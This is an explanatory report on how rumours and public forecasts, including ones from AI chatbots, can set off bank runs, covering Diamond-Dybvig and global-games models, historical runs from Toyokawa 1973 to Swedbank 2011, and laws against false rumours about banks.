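# Self-fulfilling AI statements and bank runs

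## How a statement about a bank can make itself true

A bank run happens when many depositors withdraw at once, each partly because they expect the others to. If enough depositors believe a bank is about to fail, they take their money out, and the withdrawals cause it to fail, even if the belief had no basis at first. A few words from a newspaper, a government, a neighbour or, now, an AI system can start a run.

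The American sociologist Robert Merton named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which tells the story of the Last National Bank, a flourishing bank in 1932. One Wednesday, its president notices a crowd of factory workers at the tellers' windows, although their payday is Saturday. They have come because of a rumour that the bank is insolvent, meaning that its assets are worth less than its debts. More depositors queue to withdraw their money through Wednesday and Thursday, and the bank becomes insolvent. Merton invented the bank as an illustration. His main subject was racial prejudice, where he saw the same pattern. White unionists excluded Black workers because they regarded them as strikebreakers, and this exclusion left many Black workers with little work except strikebreaking.

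Merton wrote that a self-fulfilling prophecy begins as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior", and that this behaviour then makes the false belief true. He thought this led to a "reign of error", because the prophet can point to the closed bank as proof that he was right all along.

Here, a self-fulfilling statement is one that becomes true because people believe it and act on it. This definition fits claims about the present better than forecasts. "This bank cannot pay its debts" was false of Millingville's bank on Wednesday morning and true by Thursday night. If depositors were going to believe the forecast "This bank will fail this week", it was never false, so it did not strictly become true. This report counts both as self-fulfilling. The forecaster was right, but that is no evidence that the bank was weak.

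### Why banks are exposed

Banks owe money on demand and own assets that lose value in a hurried sale. In his Nobel lecture, *Multiple Equilibria*, Dybvig (2022) gives the example of a loan to a developer with a half-completed shopping centre. The developer has no cash to repay the loan, and the unfinished building would sell for little. Buyers of second-hand loans also bid low because the bank knows which of its loans are bad and may be selling those.

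This mismatch is the service that banks sell. Savers do not know when they will need their money, and they will accept a lower return for early access to it. In *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, Diamond (2007) compares an asset with a bank deposit. The asset pays 1 if cashed early and 2 if held, while the deposit pays 1.28 early or 1.813 later. For a saver with a one in four chance of needing the money early, the deposit pays less on average (1.68 against 1.75), but a sufficiently cautious saver prefers it because it pays more if they need the money early.

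### A bank with 100 depositors

In *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, Diamond and Dybvig (1983) showed that such a bank can fail even if its loans are sound. Suppose 100 depositors each put £1 into a bank. The bank's assets will be worth £120 if held for a year and £70 if sold today. It promises each depositor £1 today or £1.10 in a year.

The bank is solvent, since £120 covers the £110 it will owe. It is also illiquid, because it cannot sell its assets quickly at full value, and the £70 they would fetch today will not cover £100 of claims. To pay out £1 now, it must sell assets that would have been worth about £1.71 next year. A £10 cushion absorbs the losses from these sales at first, and after that they fall on the depositors who stay.

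| Depositors who leave today | Share of assets the bank must sell | Value of the rest in a year | Each depositor who stays gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 14% | £102.86 | £1.10 |
| 16 | 23% | £92.57 | £1.10 |
| 28 | 40% | £72.00 | £1.00 |
| 40 | 57% | £51.43 | £0.86 |
| 60 | 86% | £17.14 | £0.43 |
| 70 or more | 100% | nothing | nothing |

If up to 16 people withdraw early, those who stay get the promised £1.10 in full. If 17 to 28 withdraw early, those who stay get less than £1.10 but at least £1. If more than 28 do, those who stay get less than £1 and would have done better to withdraw early. If everyone tries to withdraw early, the first 70 in the queue get £1 each and the other 30 get nothing.

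Now suppose that 10 of the 100 need their money today regardless, and that everyone hears a forecast of how many will leave. If the forecast is 10, the other 90 stay, because they expect £1.10 for staying and only £1 for leaving, so 10 leave. If the forecast is 100, anyone who stays expects nothing, while anyone who joins the queue has some chance of being paid, so all 100 leave. Both forecasts come true. Forecasts of 20 and 60 would be wrong. With a forecast of 20, a stayer would still get £1.07, so only the 10 who need their money leave. With a forecast of 60, everyone takes fright and all 100 leave.

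A fixed point is a forecast that is correct once people have reacted to it, and this bank has two, at 10 and at 100. The behaviour at each is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their own action alone. At 10, a depositor who joins the leavers gets £1 instead of £1.10, and at 100, a depositor who stays gets nothing instead of a 70% chance of £1. Leaving and staying also pay about the same at a balancing point near 28, but it is unstable, so a small shift in either direction would grow. Dybvig mentions the corresponding equilibrium in the original model, in which depositors choose at random, but sets it aside because it is unstable.

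There are two equilibria because of strategic complementarity, which means that an action becomes better for you as more people take it. In the small bank, staying is better by 10p when 10 people leave, but leaving is better by 14p when 40 leave and by 57p when 60 leave. Goldstein and Pauzner's *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* points out that this holds only up to a point, because the motive to withdraw is strongest when the bank only just runs out of money. Leaving is worth about 99p more than staying when 70 others leave, but only 70p more when all 99 others do, because each person in the queue is then less likely to be paid. Leaving is still better throughout that range, so the run equilibrium survives.

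The bank could prevent runs by promising only 70p on demand. Each withdrawal would then use up no more than the leaver's own share of the assets, so stayers could always count on their £1.10 and no run could start. But a saver could get the same 70p by owning a hundredth of the assets directly and selling it. Diamond and Dybvig conclude that a deposit immune to runs provides no liquidity service. They also explain that people use banks despite the risk because a deposit is still the better choice if a run is unlikely enough.

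### Weakness, panic and the choice between them

Bad loans were already known to cause bank failures, so Diamond and Dybvig assumed riskless assets to show that a bank with good loans can fail too. Their model doesn't show how often real runs happen at such banks. An older view, which they trace to the economist Irving Fisher, is that depositors run because the bank's assets have fallen below its debts.

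The two explanations are easier to combine than the debate suggests. Fundamentals, the bank's underlying strength, determine how large a scare it takes to bring the bank down. If the small bank's assets were worth £110 in a year instead of £120, the tipping point would fall from 28 withdrawals to 17. If the bank could sell them today for £90 instead of £70, it would rise to 60. So one bank can survive a rumour that brings down another that is only slightly weaker, and the failure alone does not show how much the rumour contributed.

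The model also does not determine which equilibrium occurs. Diamond and Dybvig left that to some event that everybody observes, such as a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, "a negative government forecast" or even sunspots. Economists use "sunspot" to mean an event that carries no information about fundamentals but on which people coordinate. Goldstein and Pauzner consider the missing explanation the model's main gap, and they fill it by giving each depositor slightly different private information about the bank.

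An event that starts a run has to be widely visible. For the small bank to go from 10 withdrawals to more than 28, many people must change their minds at once, and each must expect the others to do the same. Diamond observes that a newspaper story about a bank's poor performance can start a run even if many readers know it is wrong, because they may expect others to act on it. Correcting the story for one reader at a time therefore does little. To end a run that is under way, depositors have to be convinced that it will stop, and each has to know that the rest are convinced too.

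A bank is therefore safer when its depositors do not all follow the same news. In his Nobel lecture, *Financial Intermediaries and Financial Crises*, Diamond (2022) cites evidence from money market funds, which take in cash that investors can withdraw at short notice. In 2008, funds sold to institutions suffered much larger and faster runs than those sold to ordinary savers, although both held similar assets. He attributes the difference to who was watching the news. Institutions also had more money at stake per investor, so the comparison supports his explanation but does not prove it.

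### What deposit insurance changes

Deposit insurance removes the reason to run, even if the rumour persists. If the state guarantees the £1.10, a depositor does best by leaving her money in, even if she is sure that the other 99 will withdraw theirs. In the simplest version of Diamond and Dybvig's model, the guarantee costs nothing, because there is no run if everyone believes it. They argue that governments are the natural insurers, since a government can raise taxes after a run, while a private insurer has to hold reserves beforehand. A bank could also announce that it will stop paying out after 16 withdrawals. This protects the depositors who stay just as well if the bank knows how many people actually need cash. If that number varies, some of them may be unable to withdraw, and Dybvig adds that depositors may rush to withdraw before the bank stops paying.

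Federal deposit insurance seems to have reduced bank suspensions in the United States. By Merton's figures, an average of 635 banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s and 2,276 a year in the four years around the 1929 crash, compared with 28 a year in the twelve years after the insurance began. Insurance was probably not the only cause, since Congress passed other banking laws in the same period and thousands of the weakest banks had already closed.

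Deposit insurance prevents a run only if it covers enough depositors. Suppose it protects 60 of the small bank's depositors. The other 40 are still enough to pass the tipping point, and if they expect one another to leave, each has the same reason to run as before. If it protects 90, at most 20 people withdraw (the 10 uninsured and the 10 with bills to pay), a depositor who stays still gets £1.07 from the bank, and the run equilibrium disappears. The share of uninsured money therefore matters more than whether a country has a scheme at all. Most schemes cap their cover. The UK's cap rose from £85,000 to £120,000 on 1 December 2025, according to the country's compensation scheme (FSCS, 2025). Dybvig argues for full cover, citing Continental Illinois, a large American bank whose uninsured depositors ran. The regulators then covered most of them anyway, so the public bore the cost of full insurance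 and got only part of the benefit. But a guarantee gives depositors less reason to care what the bank does with their money, and Diamond and Dybvig accept that insurance would need bank regulation alongside it.

Attacks on a currency, redemptions from investment funds and panic buying in shops have the same structure as a bank run, because those who move early use up something that those who wait were counting on. A forecast of Halley's comet does not have this structure, because it has no effect on the comet. Neither does a warning of heavy traffic that keeps drivers at home, because it makes itself false, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy".

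### Where an AI system can enter

Rumours and newspaper stories have long spread claims about banks. An AI system can write or spread such claims faster and at lower cost. A depositor may withdraw their money because of a story they know is false, so the number of people who see the story, and know that others have seen it, may matter more than how convincing it is.

A system can also answer questions or issue forecasts for many people at once. If thousands of depositors ask the same chatbot whether their bank is safe, they share a single source of news, which is the condition Diamond warned about. The condition is only partly met, because each depositor sees only their own screen and has to guess what the others read. A forecaster in this position also has two correct answers, 10 and 100, and training it for accuracy alone does not favor the harmless one.

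An AI system can also move the money itself. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions on a user's behalf, can withdraw a deposit without the delay that might give a person time to reconsider, and it may be acting on a prediction of what other agents will do. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study programs that can read each other's code. They prove that two copies of a program that cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect will both defect, provided they can search through long enough proofs. Each finds a proof that the other will defect, and the proof is valid because both act on it. These are idealised programs in a two-player game, very different from software that manages deposits. Still, their rule is equivalent to telling an agent to "stay unless you are certain the others will leave", which sounds safe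 but in this game leads both programs to defect.

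## Toyokawa 1973 and other runs started by false rumours

The closest real case to Merton's invented bank is Toyokawa Shinkin Bank, a member-owned savings bank in central Japan. Depositors withdrew about ¥2 billion (roughly $7 million at the time) over a few days in December 1973, although the bank was sound. Police suspected a crime and traced the rumour from person to person. Itō, Ogawa and Sakaki published fieldwork on it in 1974, and Arima, Saito and colleagues (2019) retell the story from that fieldwork in *A Study of the Consistency Between Theoretical and Experimental Analysis of Bank Runs*.

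It began on Saturday 8 December with three schoolgirls, one of whom had a job waiting for her at the bank.

| Date | Who spoke to whom | What they said | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 December | Two girls to the friend with the job | Shinkin banks are dangerous | Nothing yet: they were teasing her about robbers |
| That night | The friend to a relative | Are shinkin banks dangerous? | The joke became a question |
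| Soon after | The relative to another, who lived near the bank | Is Toyokawa Shinkin dangerous? | The question was now about one bank |
| 9 December | The second relative to a hairdresser | Toyokawa Shinkin seems to be in danger | The question became hearsay |
| 10 December | The hairdresser to a relative, in front of a dry cleaner | The same | The dry cleaner told his wife |
| From 11 December | People around the town | Toyokawa Shinkin is going under | The hearsay became a fact |

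Nobody in this chain lied. Each person passed on roughly what they had understood, with a little less doubt than before.

On 13 December a customer borrowed the dry cleaner's telephone and told his wife to withdraw ¥1.2 million from Toyokawa Shinkin. He needed the money for business and had not heard the rumour. The dry cleaner's wife overheard him and concluded that he was taking his money out before the bank failed. She and her husband withdrew ¥1.8 million and telephoned about 20 acquaintances, one of whom, an amateur radio operator, broadcast the news. That day 59 people withdrew about ¥50 million.

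Arima and colleagues put much of the blame on this phone call, because people tend to believe what they overhear more readily than what someone tells them. They suspected a similar effect in their first laboratory experiments, where students playing depositors clicked a mouse to withdraw and did nothing to stay. The banks failed more often than theory predicted, possibly because the students could hear one another clicking. After the researchers added a second button for staying, so that everybody clicked, failures became rare. They made this change partway through and did not set out to test the effect of the sound, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

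People in the town also had reasons to be nervous. The oil crisis had set off panic buying of toilet paper the month before. A financial firm in neighbouring Toyohashi had failed in 1966, and the dry cleaner had lost money when it did. He spread the rumour to spare his friends the same loss.

### Denials that made it worse

On 14 December the bank put up a notice inviting anyone with doubts about its management to come upstairs. Depositors thought this meant a meeting about winding up the bank was under way upstairs, and staff took the notice down. Tellers tried to shorten the queue by paying out principal first and leaving the interest for later, so people decided the bank could not afford the interest. When police came to control the crowd, people assumed they were investigating the bank. These inferences are all reasonable for someone who already believes the bank is failing.

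The bank then asked newspapers and broadcasters to report that the rumour was false. The Bank of Japan announced that it saw no problem with the bank's business and sent cash through its Nagoya branch. Staff piled the banknotes a metre high and five metres wide in front of the main vault, where customers at the counters could see them. On 15 December, posters from the national shinkin associations went up in the branches, directors talked to depositors, and the crowds began to thin. When police published how the rumour had spread, some people refused to believe that three girls could have caused the run and suspected an organised plot.

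So many measures came within two days that nobody can say which one worked. The cash had an advantage over the denials because a depositor who saw it did not have to trust the bank's word or guess what the rest of the queue would do. As in Diamond's newspaper story, people may also act on a rumour they know is false. *A Study of Guide Information with Potentially Negative Impacts* (Goromaru, Washio and Kobayashi, 2022) gives the example of shoppers who know from the news that a toilet paper shortage isn't real but stock up anyway.

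The published sums differ because they cover different things. A newspaper headline of 15 December gave ¥1.4 billion while the run was still going on. The ¥2 billion figure covers the whole bank and the whole run. *Case Studies of Bank Run in Financial Institutions* (Nagaoka and Takemura, 2008) reports 1,650 withdrawals totalling about ¥490 million at the Kozakai branch alone, an average of about ¥300,000. Japan had insured deposits up to ¥1 million since 1971, so the average withdrawal was well within the guarantee, but few depositors seem to have known that the guarantee existed.

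### Rumours by email, text and social network

Thirty years later, a rumour about another Japanese bank spread by email. In December 2003 a woman in her twenties wrote that Saga Bank would go bankrupt on the 26th, and recipients forwarded the message as a chain letter. On the evening of the 25th about 200 people queued at the cash machines of the main branch, and passers-by joined them. According to Nagaoka and Takemura, customers withdrew ¥18 billion more that day than on the same day a year earlier and made 32,000 more transactions. The bank was sound, and it survived after calming its customers. Arima and colleagues mention that a local mutual-aid cooperative had failed a few months earlier.

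Rumours also started runs on two other Asian banks, both of which survived. In April 2003 a rumour that a market crash had drained ICICI Bank, a large private bank in India, spread from one town in Gujarat to several big cities. Customers withdrew 5.5 billion rupees (about $115 million) in three days, according to ATM Marketplace's *India's ICICI Bank investigating rumor that triggered ATM rush* (2003). In September 2008 text messages cast doubt on Hong Kong's Bank of East Asia, and customers withdrew about HK$2 billion in a day. The city's monetary authority rejected the rumours, and by the next day only a few branches had unusual queues, according to the South China Morning Post's *'Back to normal' BEA shrugs off HK$2b run*.

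On Sunday 11 December 2011, users of Twitter and other social networks in Latvia spread a false rumour that the Swedish-owned Swedbank was in trouble abroad. Latvians queued at its cash machines into the night and withdrew a sum in the low tens of millions of euros. The bank denied the rumour and kept refilling the machines, the police opened an investigation, and the queues were gone within days. Three weeks earlier the authorities had shut another Latvian bank, Krājbanka, so depositors had just seen that a bank could close overnight.

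It is harder to show that the rumour was false in Bulgaria. In June 2014 depositors ran on Corporate Commercial Bank during a public feud between its main owner and a politician. The central bank took over the bank, and auditors later wrote off more than 4 billion leva of its loans, so the fears about it were justified. A week after the takeover, emails and text messages warned that First Investment Bank was next. On 27 June its customers withdrew about 800 million leva (€410 million) in a few hours. The government called this an organised attack, and police arrested several people. The European Commission approved a credit line of 3.3 billion leva for Bulgarian banks. First Investment Bank drew on it and survived. Officials maintained that the bank had been sound throughout. In 2019 the European Central Bank found that it was short of about €263 million in capital, but a shortfall five years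 later is weak evidence about its condition in 2014.

Metro Bank, a British high-street bank, is another mixed case. Over a weekend in May 2019, WhatsApp messages claimed that it was about to close and urged customers to empty their safe deposit boxes. Queues formed at some London branches, and the bank replied on Twitter that the rumours were untrue. It was not about to close, and it completed a £375 million share sale within the week. But it needed the money because it had understated the riskiness of some of its loans, as it had admitted in January. Its deposits fell by about £2 billion in the first half of 2019. It is unknown how much of that fall the messages caused, because customers had been reading bad news about the bank since January.

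### Who ran on an Indian bank in 2001

*Understanding Bank Runs* (Iyer and Puri, 2012) uses much better data. In March 2001, the largest cooperative bank in Gujarat failed after lending heavily to stockbrokers. Depositors then ran on a small cooperative bank in the same city. The small bank had lent only 0.001% of its assets to the failed bank and had no money in the stock market, and the press had not mentioned it. True news about a different bank therefore triggered the run, because some depositors drew a false conclusion from it about their own bank.

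Iyer and Puri obtained a record of every transaction at the bank's head office over two years, timed to the minute. They counted depositors as runners if they withdrew more than 75% of an ordinary account between 13 and 15 March. Only 307 of 10,691 depositors, about 3%, met that definition. Of the 4,574 customers with fixed-term deposits, 249 cashed in some or all of them early.

Insurance covered the first 100,000 rupees. Among holders of ordinary accounts, 41 of the 116 people above that limit ran (35%), compared with 266 of the 10,575 below it (2.5%). Insurance therefore appears to have discouraged running, yet 87% of the runners were insured. Insured people who ran had far more to lose than those who stayed, with average balances of about 22,900 rupees compared with about 2,750. Indian depositors also had good reason to doubt that they would be paid quickly. When a bank was failing, the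 central bank typically allowed each account a single withdrawal of up to 1,000 rupees, and insurance claims took a long time. The simple argument for insurance leaves out that an insured depositor could still expect to go without most of her money for months.

Customers with closer ties to the bank were less likely to run. Runners had held their accounts for about five years on average and stayers for more than six. Only 2.3% of runners came from households that had ever borrowed from the bank, compared with 7.6% of stayers. Borrowers may have expected the bank to cancel their debts against their deposits if it failed, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because people who had already repaid their loans were also less likely to run. Borrowers might also be less prone to panic in general. To check this, Iyer and Puri looked at customers who took their first loan only after the run,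 and found no clear sign that they had been less likely to run. That group was small, so the test is only suggestive. Iyer and Puri favour the relationship itself as the explanation, through better information, trust or fear of losing access to credit.

They could also see who knew whom, because a new customer needed an introduction from an existing one. By their estimate, a depositor's chance of running was 2.8% if nobody in her circle had run. It rose to 3.6% if someone with the same introducer had run, and to about 6% if a neighbour had. When several people with the same introducer ran, about 35% of them stood next to each other in the queue, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Friends and neighbours tend to be alike, which could explain part of these patterns. In a smaller survey that took account of wealth, age and education, the effect of a shared introducer remained, while the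 effect of neighbours fell just short of statistical significance.

Contact between acquaintances was enough to spread the run to 3% of depositors without a newspaper story about the bank, although news of the larger failure was everywhere. The run stopped by itself after a few days, without a rescue or a freeze on withdrawals. That is a reason for caution about crediting official denials with ending the runs in the other cases, even though the queues disappeared after the denials were issued. Six months later, only about 7% of the depositors who ran had as much in their accounts as before.

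### What these cases can prove

These runs show that a false rumour can start a run on a sound bank without malice or evidence, but not how often this happens. An entry in an online database of American bank runs, *Bank For Savings (New York, NY)*, attributes a run in January 1914 to a servant's gossip. The bank put on extra tellers, paid out about $1 million and chose not to use its right to make depositors wait 60 days. Newspapers reported the gossip because a run followed, and had no reason to report what other servants said about other banks. Nobody counted how many such rumours went round. Suppose ten in a country started runs. The chance that a rumour would start a run was then one in two if there were 20 rumours, and one in a thousand if there were 10,000.

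The press reports a few rumours that don't lead to a large run. In 2023 someone spread false stories about two South Korean savings banks, and the regulator called them "completely unfounded", according to Asia Business Daily's *False Information Spread Inducing Bank Run on Welcome and OK Savings Bank*. Both banks kept operating. Such reports are too patchy to show how often rumours cause runs. Estimating that would require collecting rumours as they appear, before their outcomes are known.

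A second bias is that people call a rumour false largely because the bank survived. When a bank fails after a rumour, investigators usually find bad loans, and the case is recorded as one of weakness. So although all the banks above that faced an apparently false rumour survived, this doesn't show that such rumours are harmless. In October 1909, postcards warned depositors that several banks serving Japanese immigrants in California were in bad shape. The same database lists one of these runs under rumour or misinformation, but the state closed the banks, and one had assets worth only about 15% of its debts.

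The best-known Japanese example is just as hard to classify. On 14 March 1927 the finance minister told a parliamentary committee that Watanabe Bank had failed at about noon that day. Miyaji (2018) notes in *The Seventeenth Bank and Yasuda Bank in the Shōwa Financial Crisis* that this was untrue. A run followed and the bank closed, so the minister's statement came true. But Nagaoka and Takemura describe the bank as already short of cash and close to failing, and they list it under both poor management and careless remarks. The 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank is also hard to classify, although the data are better.

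The rumours in Toyokawa and Saga were only half self-fulfilling, because they caused runs but not failures. In Toyokawa a central bank was ready to supply cash, support that the small bank with 100 depositors lacked. I expect a similar rumour would be more dangerous to an institution without such support, but we cannot test that with these cases.

### Laws against false rumours about banks

Police in many countries investigate such rumours. Under Japan's penal code, anyone who damages another's credit by spreading false rumours can be imprisoned for up to three years. Police referred the sender of the Saga email to prosecutors under this provision. In Toyokawa, they investigated the same offence but concluded that nobody had committed a crime, because everyone who passed on the rumour had believed it.

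Several American states have laws against false statements about banks. Texas makes it a felony to knowingly make or pass on an untrue statement that is derogatory to a bank's financial condition, and prosecutors do not have to show that anyone withdrew money. That breadth may leave the law open to a constitutional challenge. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against false claims to military medals, and the lead opinion held that falsity alone does not remove constitutional protection. A state would have a stronger case against a lie that was likely to cause a run.

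Laws of this kind can also silence people who are right. In November 2008 Latvia's security police held an economics lecturer, Dmitrijs Smirnovs, for two days after he advised people not to keep their money in banks. The state took over Parex, one of the country's largest banks, the same month. The threat of prosecution also did not prevent the Swedbank rumours three years later.

A person who uses an AI system to write a rumour he knows is false is in the same position as one who types it himself. The Texas law is harder to apply when a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that her bank is insolvent, because somebody must know that the statement is untrue. The system is not a legal person, its operator may not know what it wrote, and the customer who forwards the answer in good faith is in the same position as the dry cleaner. The operator's position would be weaker if the bank had complained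 and the system kept repeating the claim, although the courts would have to decide whether that amounts to knowledge.

Some laws can apply even to someone who did not know a statement was false. The European Union's market abuse rules, which Britain largely kept, cover anyone who gives false or misleading signals about listed shares and knew or "ought to have known" that the information was false. An operator who ignored a well-known fault might fall under them, but only if the bank's shares or bonds are traded. A bank could also sue for defamation, which sometimes requires only carelessness, but an early claim against an AI company failed. In May 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT had falsely described a radio host, Mark Walters, as accused of embezzlement, partly because the company had warned users about errors and Walters had not shown negligence.

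Forecasts are further out of reach. If enough depositors act on one, a prosecutor will have a failed bank and an accurate forecast.

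## A model bank with a public forecast: what global games say

The model of the bank with 100 depositors has two equilibria, and nothing in it determines which one occurs, so it cannot show how much a forecast matters. Global games drop the assumption that depositors know exactly how strong the bank is. Depositors then cannot be sure what the others believe about the bank, and in many cases this one change is enough to determine the outcome.

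A global game is a coordination game in which each player sees the fundamentals with a small private error. Carlsson and van Damme introduced the idea in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993) and proved that for two players with two choices each, very small errors leave only one outcome. Morris and Shin work through that paper's main example in *Global Games* (2000). Two investors consider a joint project. Each earns θ if both invest, θ − 1 if she invests alone, and nothing if she stays out. If both know that θ is 0.3, both investing and both staying out are equilibria.

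Now suppose each investor sees θ with a small independent error. An investor whose estimate is below 0 stays out whatever the other does. If her estimate is exactly 0, there is a 50% chance that the other has a lower estimate and will stay out, so she would lose at least a half on average by investing, and she stays out too. Investors with slightly higher estimates can work this out, so they also stay out. With errors of about 0.1, the first round of this reasoning rules out investing at estimates up to 0.15, the second up to 0.25 and the third up to 0.31. The same reasoning applies downwards from 1, above which investing is profitable whatever the other does. The two lines of reasoning meet at 0.5, so each investor invests above 0.5 and stays out below it. This holds however small the errors are, but if there are none, both outcomes are possible again.

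In *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, Morris and Shin (1998) extended the argument to a large crowd of speculators. Several European currencies had been vulnerable for at least two years before speculators broke their pegs in the early 1990s, and the older theory could not explain the timing. When each speculator observes the fundamentals with a private error, there is a single critical level of fundamentals below which speculators always attack and above which they never do. Speculators may still attack a currency that all of them know to be sound, because each is unsure what the others know. Morris and Shin therefore argue that how public the information is matters more than how much of it there is.

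### The failure threshold

The bank version is short enough to derive in full. It follows Angeletos (2004), in *Morris-Shin and Global Games*, with different letters.

Let θ be the bank's strength, measured as the share of deposits it can pay out without failing. The bank fails if the share withdrawn exceeds θ. If θ is below 0, the bank fails even if nobody withdraws, and if θ is above 1, it survives even if everybody does. Between 0 and 1, whether it fails depends on how much depositors withdraw.

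Each depositor sees a private signal x, which is θ plus a normally distributed error of precision β. Precision is one divided by the variance, so β = 100 means the error has a standard deviation of 0.1. She withdraws if she thinks the chance of failure exceeds c, which depends on how much money she would lose by each mistake. If staying earns her an extra 10p when the bank survives and loses her £1 when it fails, c is about 0.09. For a depositor with full and prompt insurance, c is close to 1.

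Depositors withdraw if their signal is below some cutoff x\*, and the bank then fails if its strength is below some failure threshold θ\*. Two conditions determine these numbers. At the threshold, withdrawals are just enough to bring the bank down. Writing Φ for the normal distribution function, the share of depositors with signals below the cutoff is Φ(√β(x\* − θ\*)). Setting this equal to θ\* gives

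x\* = θ\* + Φ⁻¹(θ\*)/√β.

The other condition is that a depositor whose signal is exactly x\* is indifferent, so for her the chance that θ is below θ\* must equal c:

Φ(√β(θ\* − x\*)) = c.

Substituting the first into the second gives θ\* = 1 − c. The precision β has dropped out.

This result follows because a depositor at the cutoff has no idea whether she is more or less pessimistic than the rest, so to her every share of withdrawals from 0 to 100% is equally likely. A bank at the threshold fails if that share exceeds θ\*, which has probability 1 − θ\*, and she is indifferent when this probability equals c. Morris and Shin point out that depositors only need to treat every share of withdrawals as equally likely and do what is best on that assumption, without reasoning through endless rounds.

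A bank whose depositors have c = 0.09 is very fragile, because it survives only if it could pay out 91% of its deposits. A withdrawal fee that raised c from 0.50 to 0.55 would lower that threshold from 0.50 to 0.45. *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling* (Morris and Shin, 2001) observes that in a model with two equilibria, the same fee only shifts the range of banks for which both outcomes are possible, so it is hard to say what the fee achieves.

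### Adding a public forecast

Depositors now see a forecast y of the bank's strength, equal to θ plus a normal error of precision α, and everyone knows that everyone else sees it. It is a forecast of how much the bank can withstand, unlike the earlier forecasts of how many depositors would leave.

A depositor's best estimate of θ is now the weighted average (αy + βx)/(α + β), and its precision is α + β. The first condition stays the same, because the share withdrawing still depends on how many signals fall below the cutoff. The indifference condition becomes

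Φ(√(α+β) · [θ\* − (αy + βx\*)/(α+β)]) = c.

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides, multiplying by √(α+β) and substituting for x\* gives

α(θ\* − y) − √β·Φ⁻¹(θ\*) = √(α+β)·Φ⁻¹(c).

With α = 0 this reduces to θ\* = 1 − c, as before.

The number of solutions is easier to see after dividing the equation by √β, which makes the left side (α/√β)(θ\* − y) − Φ⁻¹(θ\*). As θ\* rises, the first term rises at the rate α/√β, while Φ⁻¹(θ\*) rises at a rate of at least √(2π), or about 2.51, which is its slope at θ\* = 0.5. If α/√β is at most 2.51, the left side always falls as θ\* rises and equals the right side only once, so each forecast gives exactly one threshold. If the ratio is higher, the left side rises over a middle range of θ\*, and some forecasts give three solutions. Because β enters through its square root, private precision has to quadruple to offset a doubling of public precision.

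The numbers are easiest with c = 0.5, which makes the right side zero. The table uses β = 100 and a bank with a true strength of 0.6. Without a forecast, depositors would use a threshold of 0.5 and the bank would survive.

| α/√β | Typical error of the forecast | Forecast y | Failure threshold θ\* | Share withdrawing from a bank of strength 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 16% |
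| 1 | 0.32 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 43% |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.4 | 0.77 | 99%: the bank fails |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.03, 0.50 or 0.97 | Almost nobody, 16% or almost everybody |

In the fourth row, a forecast of 0.4 brings down a bank whose strength is 0.6. The forecaster has not lied or been careless. Its error of 0.2 is smaller than its typical error, and it would underestimate a bank's strength by at least that much nearly one time in five.

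Averaged over all possible forecasts, this bank's chance of failing is about 21% at a ratio of 1 and 29% at a ratio of 2, compared with zero without a forecast. The more accurate forecaster is more likely to make this bank fail because, although it makes large mistakes less often, depositors react more strongly to small ones. Overly optimistic forecasts save a bank of strength 0.4, which would fail without a forecast, as often as overly pessimistic ones make this bank fail.

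At a ratio of 4, a forecast of 0.5 allows more than one outcome, as in the original model. The middle of the three thresholds is unstable, like the balancing point near 28 in the bank with 100 depositors, and the other two are stable. All forecasts between about 0.41 and 0.59 allow more than one outcome. Outside that range, the forecast almost entirely determines the outcome. The threshold is 0.99 at a forecast of 0.4 and 0.01 at a forecast of 0.6.

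Better private information has the opposite effect if the quality of the forecast stays fixed. As β rises, the ratio falls and the threshold moves back towards 1 − c, whatever the forecast.

### Why the forecast moves people so far

Each depositor learns from a public forecast both about the bank and about what the other depositors have just heard. In the example with a ratio of 2, where α = 20 and β = 100, the forecast gets a weight of one sixth in a depositor's estimate of the bank's strength, so a fall in the forecast from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers that estimate by less than 0.02. If every depositor made this adjustment but assumed that the others would behave as before, the threshold would rise only from 0.50 to about 0.52.

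But each depositor knows that the others have also seen the forecast and are now quicker to withdraw. Taking this into account raises the threshold to 0.53. The others reason the same way, and taking that into account raises it to 0.55. Further rounds of this reasoning raise the threshold until it settles at 0.77. Less than 0.02 of the total rise of 0.27 comes from what the forecast reveals about the bank.

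Morris and Shin measure this with a "publicity multiplier". When the public news gets worse, a depositor needs a better private signal to stay indifferent. The multiplier is the improvement she needs divided by the improvement she would need if only the information about fundamentals mattered. In the example, she needs a signal that is 0.34 better instead of 0.02, so the multiplier is about 17. It is largest just before multiple outcomes appear.

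The effect can persist even when depositors almost ignore the forecast in judging the bank. Suppose the typical error is 0.005 for private signals and 0.05 for the forecast. Depositors then give the forecast a weight of only 1%, but the ratio is still 2, and lowering the forecast from 0.5 to 0.4 still raises the threshold to 0.77. A depositor near the cutoff expects the others to have slightly worse signals than hers, and because everyone's signals are so close together, that slight difference is enough to put most of the others below the cutoff. However, such an accurate forecaster would almost never announce 0.4 for a bank of strength 0.6, so the forecast's extra influence would matter only for banks whose strength was already close to 0.5.

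Morris and Shin's evidence from outside the model is suggestive. They report that market briefings by conference call, with hundreds of participants, move markets more than one-to-one briefings with the same content, but they give no figures. They also cite work by the economist Michael Chwe on Super Bowl advertising, which costs more per viewer than other advertising. The firms that pay this premium tend to sell things people want more if others buy them, such as beer or the Apple Macintosh, rather than things like batteries. Chwe's comparison is better evidence than the briefings, although it relies on his judgement of which products belong in which group.

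For bank runs, Morris and Shin argue, the theory predicts that public signals affect outcomes more than the bank's true condition would justify, even after a researcher accounts for that condition. Economists have since tested announced forecasts on people in the laboratory.

### When a chatbot's answer counts as public

A chatbot answers each user separately, so whether its answers work like a public forecast depends on what users believe about one another.

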